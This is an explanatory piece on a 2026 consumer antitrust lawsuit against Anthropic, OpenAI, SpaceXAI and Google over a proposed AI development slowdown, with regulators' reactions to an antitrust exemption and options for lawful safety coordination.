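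Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies made an illegal agreement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate a slower pace of development and said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI's Sam Altman later said his company did not need to wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

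The complaint, filed on 18 September, treats this exchange as an offer and its acceptance. It cites no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs pay for AI subscriptions and argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss). If a slowdown cost each of ten million subscribers $20, the companies would owe $600 million.

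A public statement of support may fall well short of an agreement, so the plaintiffs could struggle to prove their case. But the suit gives companies a reason to keep joint pledges vague. The accord that all four defendants signed eleven days later contains no promise to slow down, though there are other plausible explanations for that.

The companies are unlikely to get a broad antitrust exemption soon. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in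 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One contributor warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

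Companies can do a lot of joint safety work without agreeing to slow down. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they already have more room for it than the debate about a waiver suggests. The Mercatus Center told US agencies that cooperation on safety testing should ordinarily fall under the rule of reason. Legal uncertainty may still discourage some cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased systems.

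A commitment to an authority could avoid much of this risk, because each company would make its promise to the government rather than to its rivals. Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, for example, the Commission could accept separate promises from three developers to hold back any model that failed a particular test. The Commission would also do the monitoring, which is risky for rivals to arrange among themselves. But the developers would have to prepare their offers separately, because agreeing beforehand on how long each would hold back a model could raise the same competition problem as a private pact.
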